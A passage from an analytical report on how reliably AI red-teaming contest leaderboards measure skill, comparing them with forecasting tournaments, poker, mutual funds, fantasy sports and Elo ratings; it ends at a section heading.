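Counting breaks is more like shooting baskets. A weak attack succeeds less often than a strong one, and less skilled red teamers don't have a wider spread of scores to make up for it. In the coin-toss model of attempts, people with lower success rates have a narrower spread.

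In a simulated tournament, 300 red teamers with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 6% each make 500 independent attempts. The winner is one of the 20 most skilled about two-thirds of the time, and one of the top 50 about 95% of the time. If many attempts share an idea, so that the 500 are equivalent to only about 61 independent ones, the top 20 win just over a third of the time and someone from outside the top 50 wins about 30% of the time. Even then, the most skilled person has the best chance of winning, and the chance falls steadily with true rank.

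Other simulations of point scoring show that the most skilled person often loses a large contest, though usually to someone almost as good. InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth* describes one by the economist Robert Frank in which skill makes up 98% of the score and luck 2%. The most skilled person wins 22% of the time among 1,000 entrants and 6% among 100,000. But if skill and luck both run from 0 to 100, the winner is at most about two points less skilled than the best entrant. A simulation in the magazine Significance gives luck 5% of the weight and selects 450 people from 100,000. Those selected average 92 out of 100 on merit, against 75 for the whole field, and 69 on luck, which is also above average. This kind of error is less of a problem than Aldous's paradox for a recruiter who wants several good red teamers.

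Red teamers can still choose risky approaches, and the prizes in the 2025 challenge gave them mixed incentives to do so. The pool that paid contestants in proportion to their breaks offered no reason to take risks, since an extra break was worth the same to everyone. But job interviews went only to the top ten, and tenth place took 835 breaks, according to Gray Swan. A contestant on track for 700 was unlikely to get an interview anyway, so taking a risk could hardly hurt their chances of one.

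### Contest rules that bring luck back

The comparison with basketball assumes many separate chances to score, with the same reward for each success. Real contests often depart from this.

A small number of behaviours is one source of luck. Gray Swan's weekly Proving Ground has four per wave. Suppose one red teamer has a 70% chance of breaking each behaviour on a given model and another has a 50% chance. Over four behaviours, the weaker one finishes ahead 17% of the time and ties 24% of the time. Over 44, the number in the 2025 challenge, the weaker one finishes ahead about 2% of the time. These figures treat the behaviours as independent, but Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that a large set of attacks may be the same one repeated. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) removed duplicates before building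 a benchmark from its contest's results, but a leaderboard that counts breaks still includes them.

Even a low rate of judging errors can distort results, because most attempts fail. If an attacker succeeds on 2% of 500 attempts, that is 10 real breaks. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of the failures adds about five false ones. Jain writes in *Securing Agents in the Wild* that simple automated judges often mistake safe refusals for successful attacks. With a single judge and unlimited attempts, a contestant can also keep submitting borderline answers until one is accepted. Combining judges helps if their mistakes are independent. Three such judges, each wrong 10% of the time, give a wrong majority verdict 2.8% of the time. Appeals do less to correct false breaks, because contestants have no reason to appeal against a mistake in their favour.

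Speed decides the ranking when the best contestants run out of things to break. In the Arena's first contest, clever red teamers could usually break even the most robust models within about a day, Fredrikson told Kahn. The five leaders of the 2025 challenge may also have run out. They tied at 924 breaks each, which equals 44 behaviours on 21 of the 22 models, although other combinations give the same total. Their order therefore depended on speed, and so partly on time zones and free weekends. Microsoft broke ties by the average time of a team's first solution to each level, which reduces the effect of any single lucky solution.

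Prizes for being first add the most luck, because each has only one winner. Although those five leaders had the same number of breaks, their total winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, and the person in fourth place won the most. The first-break fund was large enough for 86 bounties of $300. Suppose one red teamer works twice as fast on average as each of 50 equally matched rivals, and each person's chance of a break stays constant over time. The faster person has a 2 in 52 chance, or about 4%, of winning a given bounty. Over all 86, that person can expect about 3.3 bounties and each rival about 1.7. A recruiter could learn something from a person's total, but very little from a single first break.

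## Whether top forecasters stay on top

Simulations show how luck could affect a ranking, but not how much it affects rankings of real people. The best evidence on real people comes from tournaments in forecasting world events, where researchers ranked large numbers of volunteers, picked out the top scorers and scored them again on new questions. The volunteers were forecasters, so the findings apply to red teamers only by analogy.

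### How the Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), the project identified talent by a single measure, a person's rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and generally had more than 100 questions. It invited the top 2% to work as "superforecasters" in the next season.

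The first group qualified on a slightly shorter record. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,246 people started the first season, and 85 questions counted towards their scores. The project had randomly assigned them to 12 conditions, which combined three levels of training with four ways of working: alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market. It then put the top five people from each condition, 60 in all, into five elite teams of 12.

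The first superforecasters were therefore the best in their own conditions, not necessarily in the whole field. An untrained person who worked alone competed only against other untrained people who worked alone. Only three of the 12 conditions involved teams, so 45 of the 60 superforecasters went from working without a team to working in one made up entirely of top performers. Their circumstances improved just as the researchers began to check whether their success would last.

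### Two figures that don't fit together

The two figures most often cited in popular accounts are a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and the share of superforecasters who remained superforecasters a year later, about 70%. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) repeats both as evidence that the results weren't luck. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) also gives both and traces them to a single page of *Superforecasting*, the popular book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner.

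If scores follow a normal distribution, a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 implies that only about 27% of one year's top 2% will be in the top 2% the next year. For 70% of the top group to stay there, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, far higher than any forecasting study has found from one year to the next.

Part of the gap may come from the definition of staying a superforecaster. Kokotajlo takes it to mean staying in the top 2%, but it isn't clear of which group. In the second season the superforecasters were in their own experimental condition, so the project could no longer rank them against the same peers. A looser standard would make 70% unremarkable, since with a correlation of 0.65, about 70% of one year's top 2% would finish in the next year's top 12%. If keeping the status only meant being invited to continue, the rate would depend on the project's policy as well as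 on people's scores.

Persistence at the very top could also be higher than the correlation across all forecasters suggests if a few people are much better than the rest. But the most likely explanation is that the elite teams made their members better forecasters.

### Regression and improvement at the same time

The project's researchers made a stronger claim than 70% retention. In 2014 Mellers and colleagues reported "no evidence" that the superforecasters had regressed to the mean in their second year. A later paper from the same group, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, describes them as "defying expectations of regression toward the mean 2 years in a row".

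That should be nearly impossible for a group chosen by a score that partly reflects luck, and a correlation of 0.65 is consistent with luck playing a large part. In Aldous's simulated tournament, moderately accurate forecasters usually beat the best ones, which is another reason to doubt that a top 2% could keep its lead unaided. Kokotajlo also makes a milder claim than the papers, reporting "some regression to the mean". If 30% of the superforecasters lost their status, some individuals clearly did fall back.

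A rough calculation shows how the correlation of 0.65, the 70% retention and the missing regression could all be true together. With a correlation of 0.65, the top 2% should fall from an average of 2.42 standard deviations above the mean to 1.57 the next year, a drop of 0.85. If something about being a superforecaster raised everyone in the group by 0.85 while the rest of the field stayed where it was, the improvement would offset the drop. The group's average would then stay the same, and about 68% of its members would clear the original 2% cutoff again.

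An improvement of that size is plausible. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.30 between accuracy and membership of an ordinary team, to which the project had assigned people at random. If half of the forecasters are in teams, that equals an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations over working alone. Three quarters of the first superforecasters had not been in a team before. Elite teams probably offered a larger advantage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that their members were more likely than people in other groups to share relevant news and question their teammates. Being named a superforecaster may also have made people work harder.

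The superforecasters had a large lead in their second year. On the project's version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. The table gives average scores from the 2014 paper at three points in the life of a question.

| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
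| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The group concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". It is hard to say how large each part was, because the project put all 60 top scorers into elite teams. If it had moved only a random half of them, the scores of the rest would have shown how much of the first year's success was lasting skill. This matters to anyone who selects people, because finding the right individuals is less important if the top scorers were mostly created. In that case, good teammates and a sense of being chosen might have done nearly as much for the people who ranked just below them.

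Mellers and colleagues (2015) provide better evidence that early success lasts without any special treatment. They studied 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, excluding the elite teams. After the first 25 questions had closed, of which people had answered 15 on average, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups through the remaining 174 questions. The gap between the groups lasted for the full two years and averaged 0.54, compared with a standard deviation of 0.29 in people's overall scores.

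Picking the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters by their long-run averages would have produced a gap of about 0.94 in a normally distributed field. So a ranking based on about 15 answers captured a little over half of the gap a perfect ranking would have. Some of the gap it captured came from people's circumstances, because many forecasters kept the same training and team arrangements in both years. The sample also includes only people who stayed for two years, and those who lost interest after a bad start may have behaved differently.

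### Lower figures from other comparisons

The correlation of 0.65 is at the high end of those researchers have found. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected others, most of them from the same project. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and receive Brier scores. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and are ranked by their earnings.

| What researchers compared | Correlation |
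|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, random halves of each person's questions | 0.74 |
| Good Judgment Project polls, ranks in seasons 2 and 3 | 0.37 |
| Good Judgment Project polls, ranks in seasons 3 and 4 | 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project markets, ranks in seasons 2 and 3 | 0.25 |
| Good Judgment Project markets, ranks in seasons 3 and 4 | 0.18 |
| Later tournament, volunteers, earlier and later questions in one season | 0.36 |
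| Later tournament, paid workers, earlier and later questions in one season | 0.54 |

In the normal model, the two season-to-season figures for polls imply that 11% to 14% of the top 2% of forecasters would be in the top 2% again the next season. For markets, the range is 5% to 7%. These rates are well above the 2% expected by chance, but they still imply that most top forecasters would not repeat.

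The largest figure comes from comparing random halves of a person's questions, which is the least demanding test because both halves cover the same months. Between seasons, people change jobs, lose interest or find new methods. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the typical correlation in performance between seasons at about 0.45 and conclude that assessments of skill become less reliable with time. Kokotajlo suspects that the figures for volunteers understate how predictable the performance of full-time staff would be, since a volunteer who falls ill may stop reading the news.

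The last two rows differ partly because the paid workers answered more questions per person than the volunteers. Both groups took part in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a second IARPA tournament, held in 2018 and 2019. The volunteers in its first season answered 14 questions each on average, so each half of the comparison rested on about seven. The paid workers in its second season averaged 55. By the Spearman–Brown formula, four times as many questions would raise the volunteers' correlation of 0.36 to about 0.69. The paid workers' correlation was 0.54, perhaps because they all had to make at least five forecasts a session and so differed less in commitment.

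Scoring rules also affect how stable rankings look. The Good Judgment Project's leaderboards gave anyone who skipped a question the median score for their experimental condition. People who answered few questions therefore finished near the middle whatever their ability, and their rank could change a lot if they became more active. The research papers generally scored only the forecasts people had made. The leaderboards also compared people only with others in the same condition. A correlation across the whole field is slightly higher, because someone who stays in a good team for two years has an advantage in both years. Teams and training together account for about 12% of the variance in accuracy, and removing all of it would reduce a correlation of 0.65 to about 0.60.

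Rankings by market earnings persisted least, although the markets used the same questions and had similar participants. A trader's earnings depend on how much they stake and when, so a few large bets can determine their rank for the season, whereas an average of Brier scores weights every question equally. Contests with the same task can therefore differ greatly in how well their rankings predict later ones.

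In all of these comparisons, people kept doing the same kind of task. Tetlock's 2005 study of professional experts comes closer to testing whether skill carries over to a new one. Experts' scores on questions inside their specialty correlated with their scores on questions outside it at 0.39 for calibration (how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events) and 0.31 for discrimination (how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't). The Good Judgment Project's volunteers seemed to have a more general skill. When the 2015 study grouped questions by region, format and length, people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for a large proportion of the variation. But all of these questions were about world affairs, so people could use the same research habits. A red teamer who moves from chatbots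 to agents with tools may face a bigger change.

### How many questions are enough

Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test*, a post by one of the original superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from people who made a few lucky guesses. The comparison of the best and worst 100 forecasters suggests that a much shorter record is useful. Both can be right, because separating the top and bottom of a field is far easier than finding its top 2%.

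People's scores on two random halves of the questions, with about 21 questions per person in each half, had a correlation of 0.74. The Spearman–Brown formula therefore implies a reliability of about 0.40 for five questions, 0.57 for ten, 0.87 for 50 and 0.93 for 100. These questions carried a lot of information, since most stayed open for weeks or months and the project scored people's current forecast every day.

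However, asking more questions in one season doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by changes between seasons. Suppose a 50-question record has a correlation of 0.41 with the next season's results, about the average of the two poll figures. A 20-question record from the same season would have a correlation of about 0.37. Most of the uncertainty about the next season would remain even if the first had thousands of questions.

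Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used both seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to track how well accuracy could be predicted as evidence accumulated. They sorted the questions by the date when the answer became known. For the 216 volunteers active from the start of the first season, they estimated skill after every ten answers, up to 80. At each point, they combined this estimate with the volunteers' activity so far, pre-tournament test results, age, sex and education, and measured how well the combination predicted accuracy on the other 108 questions.

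At the start, only the tests and personal details were available. By the time 20 questions had closed, past performance was the more important source of information, and its importance grew as more questions closed. In the first season, however, the best predictor until about 40 questions had closed was the number of forecasts a person had made, rather than their past accuracy. This number partly reflects how often people revised their forecasts, since the analysis separately counted how many different questions each person had answered. In the second season, paid workers had to do similar amounts of work, and past accuracy was the best predictor as soon as it became available. When a contest lets people choose how much work to do, an early record can therefore identify committed people before it identifies accurate ones.

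The scoring method also mattered. Himmelstein and colleagues compared three estimates of skill. The first was average accuracy, adjusted for the difficulty of each question. The second also adjusted for timing, because forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. The third used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that separate strong from weak performers. After 80 questions had closed, models using the first estimate accounted for 34% of the lasting differences between the volunteers, compared with 41% with the timing adjustment and 57% with item response theory.

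The amount of evidence about each person depends on how many forecasts they have made, not just on how many questions have closed. In the second season, the best method accounted for only 35% of the differences after 80 questions and needed 200 to reach 53%. By the 80-question mark, the volunteers had made an average of 203 forecasts each, compared with 34 for the paid workers.

The study then tested its predictions on questions not used to build the models. In the first season, with records based on 60 questions, simple accuracy had a correlation of 0.28 with later accuracy, and the item-response estimate had a correlation of 0.41. In the second season, with records based on 150 questions, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.55. These are lower than the percentages above might suggest, partly because luck also affects the later scores, but they better reflect what a selector would experience.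 Even with months of data, the item-response estimate left most of the variation in people's later scores unexplained.

A rough estimate of skill is enough for some purposes, such as weighting people's forecasts in a combined crowd forecast. When the researchers used the rankings to give better forecasters more weight, the crowd's Brier score in the first season fell from 0.271 to between 0.236 and 0.251, depending on the method. In the second season it fell from 0.339 to about 0.324 with any of the estimates based on past accuracy. Most of the benefit came from separating skilled from unskilled people at all, and refining the estimates added little. An employer who hires one person has no others to offset a bad choice, as a crowd forecast does.

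### Signals that arrive before the results

A forecaster's accuracy is unknown until the events have happened, so researchers have looked for signals that are available sooner. In the second study of their 2023 chapter, Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many of these signals using data from 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and checked how well each signal in one half predicted accuracy in the other. The table also shows how consistent each signal was between the halves, except for signals that don't vary by question, such as test results.

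| Signal | Consistency between halves | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| The same, first forecasts only | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Making small updates rather than large ones | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning tests | – | 0.27 |
| Confident first forecasts | 0.91 | 0.15 |
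| Political knowledge test | – | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | – | About 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The last row is an extreme case of reliability without validity. Some people consistently rated themselves as more expert than others did, and their ratings were unrelated to their accuracy. How often a person updates is also almost perfectly stable, but it is only moderately informative about accuracy.

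Closeness to the crowd's forecast can help identify accurate forecasters before the outcomes are known, because a crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members. The measure is useful after only a few events. In another study that the chapter describes, 175 people forecast 11 events, and closeness to the crowd on five or six of the events had an average correlation of 0.44 with accuracy on the rest. However, the measure favours conventional people. It separates poor forecasters from average ones better than it separates good from excellent, and it may miss an accurate forecaster with unusual views. Red-teaming contests have no crowd forecast to compare people with, and a sponsor may want unusual approaches.

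Another measure, the contribution score, rewards originality. It is how much worse a crowd's forecast gets when one person is removed. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of 19 equally skilled people who make the same forecast and a twentieth who makes a very different one. The twentieth may know something the others don't, and an individual accuracy score doesn't measure that. Their comparison doesn't include contribution scores, which were hard to reproduce with the data, so it is unclear how well these scores predict later accuracy.

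Forecasters' behaviour predicted their accuracy better than their descriptions of themselves did. People who revised their forecasts often and in small steps tended to be more accurate, so part of what lasts is effort. A person's final forecasts on a set of questions were a more consistent measure (0.83) than their first ones (0.68), and Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that willingness to keep updating may explain this. In the 2015 study, people who spent longer on a question before answering were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.30. People who answered more questions tended to be slightly less accurate in that study, and the association was somewhat stronger in the chapter's data. Most red-teaming leaderboards add up successes, so they would have rewarded those people despite their lower accuracy.

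Reasoning tests were the best signal a selector can collect in advance, though their value was modest and may fade. Mellers and colleagues found that scores on a pattern-recognition test correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the tournament's first 50 questions, but at only 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have narrowed the gap between high and low scorers. These correlations probably understate how much reasoning ability matters in the general population, because the volunteers were an unusual group. They averaged 2.10 on one three-question reasoning test, compared with 2.18 for students at MIT.

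Credentials predicted forecasting accuracy less well than the tests did. Among the studies in the chapter, physicians who worked on a clinical trial were no better at predicting its outcome than independent observers. Two studies compared forecasting accuracy with a standard measure of scientists' publications and citations, and found correlations of zero and 0.15. In Tetlock's study of political experts, those whom the media and policymakers consulted most were more overconfident. These findings support opening a contest to everyone, including people without relevant credentials, even if the contest's own ranking is unreliable.

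The chapter also tested which signals add something once a selector has the others, using a regression that drops any predictor that contributes too little. Before any results were available, closeness to the crowd and confidence in first forecasts were the most useful signals, followed by updating, and reasoning tests added very little. When the researchers included past accuracy on the other half of the questions, which numbered in the dozens, the regression dropped the tests but kept closeness to the crowd, confidence and the size of updates. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition had similar results for tests. Test scores and personal details alone correlated at about 0.2 with later accuracy, and adding them to the item-response estimates of past accuracy slightly lowered the correlation in both seasons.

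### A one-hour test

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that grew out of this work, has tried to replace the long tournament with a short exam. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper that Himmelstein and colleagues first posted in November 2024, describes a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Some tasks measure whether people revise a probability correctly after receiving new information, and others test whether they treat 9 in 100 as larger than 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number.

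Telling the Future reports that in an early version of the paper, the full test accounted for more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere, and the reasoning tasks alone for about 40%. In the latest version, the figure for the full test is 75%. That is equivalent to a correlation of 0.87, much higher than the 0.2 or 0.3 that earlier batteries of tests achieved. The improvement comes partly from using tasks that resemble forecasting more closely, and partly from including forecasting itself. Because the test includes forecasting, it takes an hour to sit but the full score isn't available until the events have happened, a month or more later.

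The test is less effective at finding the very best forecasters. Telling the Future notes that the early version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the elite. In the latest version, two thirds of existing superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a selector who kept only the top quarter would have rejected a third of them. But the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Depending on who else took the test, superforecaster-level accuracy may be much more common than a 2% cutoff implies. If so, many people just below the cutoff in the original tournament could have been as good as those just above it.

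Follow-up work has focused on measurement. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a set of conference slides from 2025, applies item response theory to the test, which can be used to calculate how much each question reveals about a person's skill. According to the slides, these calculations are harder to use in practice than in ordinary exams. One difficulty is that a forecasting question has no fixed correct answer when people take the test, and even an excellent forecaster will score badly on some questions when unlikely events happen.

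## Skill and chance in poker, investing, machine-learning and hacking contests

Researchers have also measured how much performance persists in other competitions, often because the answer has financial consequences. In the United States, for example, the legality of online poker has depended on whether skill or chance dominates the game. Four of the tests these researchers use would also work on a red-teaming contest if its organizers kept the right records. The people studied are card players, golfers, investors and data scientists, so the results apply to red teamers only by analogy.

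### Following people with good records

Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, identified strong players before the 2010 World Series of Poker and compared their results with everyone else's. The series had 57 tournaments and 32,496 players. Levitt and Miles classed 720 players as highly skilled because they appeared in a published ranking, had won a World Series event before or were among the 250 biggest winners of 2009. Together, these 720 won 30.5% more than they paid in entry fees, while the other players lost 15.6% of theirs.

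The gap looks larger when measured in money, because a few prizes are enormous. In a typical event, 200th place paid about $2,700 and first place $571,000. Without the Main Event, which took 36% of all entry fees, the skilled players gained 9.8% and the others lost 13.8%. The advantage is smaller and steadier when measured by how often skilled players won money or finished ahead of others. They won some prize money 12% more often than average. When Levitt and Miles paired each skilled player with each of the other players in the same tournament, the skilled one finished higher in 54.9% of the pairs in which at least one won money. Similarly, baseball teams that had reached the previous year's playoffs won 55.7% of their games against teams that hadn't. The skilled group was clearly better on average, but a single tournament revealed very little about which of two players was better.

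The value of a good record depended on what kind of record it was:

| Reason for the label | Players | Return, all events | Return without the Main Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLUFF magazine's top 250 | 236 | +36.3% | +3.2% |
| PokerPages.com's top 250 | 220 | +29.0% | +14.2% |
| World Poker Tour ranking | 86 | +18.8% | +12.4% |
| Card Player magazine's top 250 | 209 | +8.8% | +10.2% |
| Top money winners of 2009 | 232 | +8.0% | +6.5% |
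| Any earlier World Series victory | 311 | −14.3% | −16.3% |
| None of these | 31,776 | −15.6% | −13.8% |

Past champions did about as badly as players with no label. A single victory, perhaps many years earlier, predicted results much less well than a recent ranking. The champions still won prize money 7% more often than average, so bad luck with the largest prizes may explain part of their losses. The order of the published rankings is unreliable, because leaving out one tournament changes it completely.

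*Poker Superstars* (Croson, Fishman and Pope, 2008) had less complete data, covering only the top 18 finishers in each of 81 high-stakes poker tournaments and 48 professional golf tournaments. It tested whether past results predicted the order within each 18. Players who had reached a top 18 before finished 0.8 places higher in poker and 1.4 places higher in golf than those who hadn't, and the difference between the games could easily be chance. Past results explained at most 2.8% of the variation in finishing place, equivalent to a correlation of 0.17. The top 18 differ much less in skill than the whole field does, so this weak correlation doesn't mean that golf is a game of luck.

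Levitt and Miles point out another problem with studying only finalists. A player who gambles for first place will often go out early, but will have a large stack of chips when the gamble works. Records of finalists include only the gambles that worked, so they make the gambler look more skilled than a cautious player with the same average result. An organiser who kept records only of prize-winners would overrate red teamers who gamble in the same way.

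Online poker provides much longer records. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) ranked 36,570 people who had played at least 1,000 hands in six months, then ranked the 20,632 who were still playing over the next six months. It ranked them by average winnings per hand and, separately, by that average divided by its standard error, which accounts for how many hands people played and how much risk they took.

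| Players in the top tenth for the first six months | Ranked by average winnings | Ranked by the adjusted measure |
|---|---|---|
| In the top tenth again | 13.6% | 20.7% |
| In the bottom tenth | 12.3% | 5.4% |

If only chance determined the results, every figure in the table would be 10%. When players were ranked by average winnings, the best were almost as likely to finish at the bottom as to stay at the top. People who play few hands or take large risks have extreme averages, so they fill both ends of the ranking. A leaderboard that ranked red teamers by attack success rate without requiring a minimum number of attempts would have the same problem.

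But the adjusted measure rises with effort as well as skill. For a player with a fixed advantage per hand, it grows with the square root of the number of hands, so a modest winner who plays constantly can outrank a better player who plays occasionally. The number of hands people played in the first period (on a logarithmic scale) and their adjusted score in that period each explained 4.9% of the variation in their adjusted scores in the second.

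To run this kind of test, a red-teaming organiser would need to track each person under one identity across contests, list everyone who entered, and decide who counts as skilled before the later contest starts. It would also need to record each person's attempts or hours. The skilled players in the World Series of Poker entered six times as many tournaments as the others, so comparing total winnings would have mixed skill with how often people played.

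### Comparing results with a world of pure luck

Another test is to calculate how much results would vary by luck if everyone were equally skilled, then check whether real results vary more. According to Cochrane's notes on mutual funds, if a fund's returns have a standard deviation of σ from one period to the next, luck should make average returns over T periods differ between funds by only about σ/√T. Any wider spread is evidence of skill.

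Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, applied a more elaborate version to 3,156 US funds from 1984 to 2006. They preferred it to following past winners because a ranking based on a short record sorts funds largely by luck. For each fund, they estimated alpha, the average return beyond that of a comparable passive portfolio. They then subtracted that alpha from the fund's monthly returns, creating an artificial fund with the same ups and downs but no advantage. Next, they drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again over those same months. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how the ranking would look if every true alpha were zero.

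The table compares this picture with the real funds, using alphas divided by their standard errors so that funds with short or erratic records don't dominate.

| Position among the funds | Simulation with zero alpha | Real funds before expenses | Real funds after expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.19 | −2.84 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
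| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 3.03 | 2.47 |

Before expenses, the best funds did better than in the simulation and the worst did worse, so managers probably do differ in skill. Fama and French estimate that true alphas have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. After expenses, the fund at the 95th percentile did slightly worse than the 95th-percentile fund in a simulation where every manager just covers costs. Real differences in skill can therefore be too small to repay what investors spend on them. A company that pays for a long selection process could face the same problem.

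Estimates of skill depend on the details of the simulation. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that Fama and French's method can miss real skill because it includes funds with as few as eight months of data. When a random draw includes few of a short-lived fund's months, the fund can get an extreme result by chance. These extremes make the simulated results too spread out, so real top performers look ordinary by comparison. Kosowski and colleagues found much more skill, but Harvey and Liu show that their method tends to detect skill even in artificial data that contain none. With Harvey and Liu's corrections, such as leaving out funds with less than 60 months of data, the evidence for skill falls between the two earlier findings.

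Attempts that share an idea would cause a similar problem in a red-teaming contest. Suppose contestants make 500 attempts each and average 10 breaks, with a standard deviation of 15 between contestants. If attempts were independent, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 3, and lasting differences between contestants would account for 96% of the variance. If contestants instead made 25 attempts with each idea, and the results of those attempts had a correlation of 0.3, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 9, and the share would fall to 64%. The organiser would need the text of every attempt, including failures, to group the attempts by idea and choose between these figures.

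Even then, the test could show only that the leaderboard isn't pure luck, not what the leaders are good at.

In *Luck and the Law*, Getty, Li and colleagues (2018) ran two comparisons on fantasy sports, where people pick a virtual team of real athletes within a budget and score points from the athletes' real performances. The operator FanDuel supplied the data and paid for part of the work but had no editorial control. The researchers first compared real entrants with 100 random teams generated for each day of competition. The entrants beat the random teams 95% of the time in basketball, 86% in American football, 73% in baseball and 68% in ice hockey.

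This shows that choices matter in the game, but not that some entrants choose better than others. If everyone followed the same good advice, they would all beat the random teams, but luck would still determine how they ranked against one another. Similarly, if people in a red-teaming contest found more breaks than a script that sends stock attacks, we still wouldn't know which of them to hire.

The other comparison does address differences between people. Getty and colleagues set each person's share of wins in the first half of a season against their share in the second, and calculated

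R* = 1 − B/A,

where B is the variance of the difference between the two halves and A is the variance of their sum. In a game of pure luck, A and B are equal and R* is 0. If everyone repeats their first-half result exactly, B is 0 and R* is 1. Apart from the weights that the researchers gave to different players, R* is equal to 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. That is the Spearman–Brown formula for two rounds, so R* is roughly the reliability of a whole season's record.

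R* passed one half when the researchers limited the sample to people with at least about 5 games in basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in football or 40 in hockey. Most of those people had played more than the minimum, so the figures understate how many games an individual needs.

Getty and colleagues also found that people tended to quit after a run of losses. To avoid counting this as a lack of skill, they removed everyone's last five games. Even so, the people who had played least won 48% of the time and those who had played most won 61%. An organiser who correlated red teamers' scores across two waves would similarly miss anyone who quit after a bad first wave, whether they did badly through lack of skill or bad luck.

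### Rating players by whom they beat

Chess ratings provide a third way to measure skill. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than an opponent's has an expected chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result was less expected. *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker* (Lambrecht, 2020) explains how to use these ratings to measure skill and chance in a game. Researchers choose the adjustment size that gives the most accurate predictions, measured by squared error as in the Brier score, and then look at how widely the ratings spread. If even the best players have ratings close to everyone else's, nobody can predict the winner of a match with much confidence.

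Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) describes a study in which Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler fitted such ratings to more than four million online games. The ratings' standard deviation was over 170 points in chess and at most 30 in poker and skat, a German card game. By the formula, a player rated one standard deviation above an opponent wins about 73% of the time in chess but only 54% in poker. The researchers also made an artificial game that was half luck by replacing every other chess result with a coin toss, and its standard deviation was 45. Because the standard deviations for poker and skat were lower than that, they concluded that both games involve more luck than skill.

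The spread of ratings is not proportional to the amount of skill in a game, though. Making half the chess results random reduced the spread by about three quarters, so poker's spread of 30 doesn't mean that it contains about a sixth as much skill as chess. Small advantages also add up over many games, and after about 100, a poker player who is one standard deviation better than the opponent has a 75% chance of having won more of them.

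Lambrecht used the method to compare versions of two-player poker. The table shows how often a player at the 99th percentile of skill should beat one at the 1st, and how many matches it takes before the better player has at least a 75% chance of winning most of them.

| Version and entry fee | Better player wins | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Omaha, regular, $3.50 | 68.8% | 3 |
| Texas Hold'em, regular, $3.50 | 66.9% | 5 |
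| Omaha, fast, $3.50 | 55.4% | 39 |
| Texas Hold'em, fast, $3.50 | 54.4% | 59 |
| Texas Hold'em, fast, $60 | 54.1% | 67 |

In the fast version, players start with a third as many chips and have less time for each decision, so a few hands often settle the match. This change alone increases the number of matches needed in Texas Hold'em from 5 to 59. A contest that tests the same skill in the same people can therefore produce much less reliable results if each round is too short.

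Red teamers don't play against one another, but an organiser could treat each target, meaning a behaviour on a particular model, as an opponent. A red teamer would win the match by scoring a break within a fixed number of attempts. Targets would then have ratings too, so the organiser could compare people who had attacked different ones. Counting every attempt as a match would be a mistake, because 25 rewordings of one idea would move a rating as much as 25 separate tests. The organiser would also have to repeat some behaviours and models from one contest to the next. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether the new contestants were better or the new targets were easier.

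### Scoring entries again on hidden data

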